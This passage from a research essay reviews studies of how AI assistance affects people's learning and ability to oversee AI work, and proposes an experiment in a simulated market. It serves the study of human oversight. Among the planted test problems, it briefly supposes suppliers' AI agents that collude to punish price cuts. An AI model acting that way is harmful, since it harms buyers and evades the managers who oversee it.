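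They acknowledge that in most fields, later experience exposes many errors. The argument is strongest where the first failure, such as a financial crisis, would do too much damage for people to rely on learning from it. It is still an argument rather than an experimental finding, but measuring how often different models miss the same planted errors would test part of it.

### What people learn with AI's help

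Even an excellent AI analyst can leave its user with a poor understanding. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to oversee AI-written programs. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

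The programmers' quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the AI. Those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written averaged at least 65%, while those who let it do most of the writing or debugging averaged less than 40%. However, the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

A larger trial suggests that the design of the AI can determine whether students do worse without it afterwards. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different help with maths practice. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same.

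AI can also improve people's understanding. Greg Kestin and colleagues tested a specially designed AI tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much from it as from a well-taught class, in less time. But their teachers already understood the material and had prepared it for them. No one has prepared such lessons on new events in AI-run operations, such as a same-day change in freight prices.

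These trials don't quite match an overseer's situation. A manager can keep the AI open while she investigates, so what she remembers without it matters less. She still needs to notice when its explanation is wrong, and more detail may not help her do that. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a simple program's estimate of a flat's value. Their predictions were most accurate when the program used only two facts about the flat instead of eight and they could see how it worked. But seeing how it worked also made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

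### The missing experiment

None of these experiments increases both the number of operations and the amount of AI analysis, then measures what people understand. Bansal and colleagues varied how many options their agents considered, but no person had to explain the market. Engels and colleagues varied the capability gap between the two AI systems, also without human participants. Shen and Tamkin measured people's understanding but gave everyone the same small tasks.

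A suitable experiment could use a simulated market like Magentic Marketplace, which is free to use and adapt. Researchers would recruit 480 people who manage purchasing and randomly assign each of them to one of 12 groups of 40. The groups would differ in three respects:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Deals per day | 500 or 50,000 |
| Ties among deals | Independent, or linked through prices and delivery slots |
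| AI analysis | None, a basic budget, or 100 times the basic budget |

The researchers would plant several problems, such as a freight price that jumps because many agents react to each other, or two suppliers' agents that punish price cuts. They would know the right answers because they could rerun the market without each suspected cause. After an hour with the records, the managers would close the AI and write down why costs rose, what would have prevented it, what would happen next week if nothing changed, and how confident they were.

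The most useful comparison would be between managers who had 500 deals and the basic budget and managers who had 100 times as many deals and 100 times the budget. If the two groups scored about the same, analysis would have kept up with volume. If the second group did worse only when deals were linked, that would suggest complexity was the cause. If it did worse even though the AI's report contained the right answers, the limit would be how much people can absorb in an hour. With scores that typically vary by 20 points from person to person, groups of 40 would probably be enough to detect a 13-point difference, which is smaller than the one Shen and Tamkin found.

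An hour is too short to show whether people lose skill or stop paying attention, so the same managers should return every week for three months. Another version could split the records between two firms that each see only their own, because a real supplier is unlikely to hand over its agent's logs.
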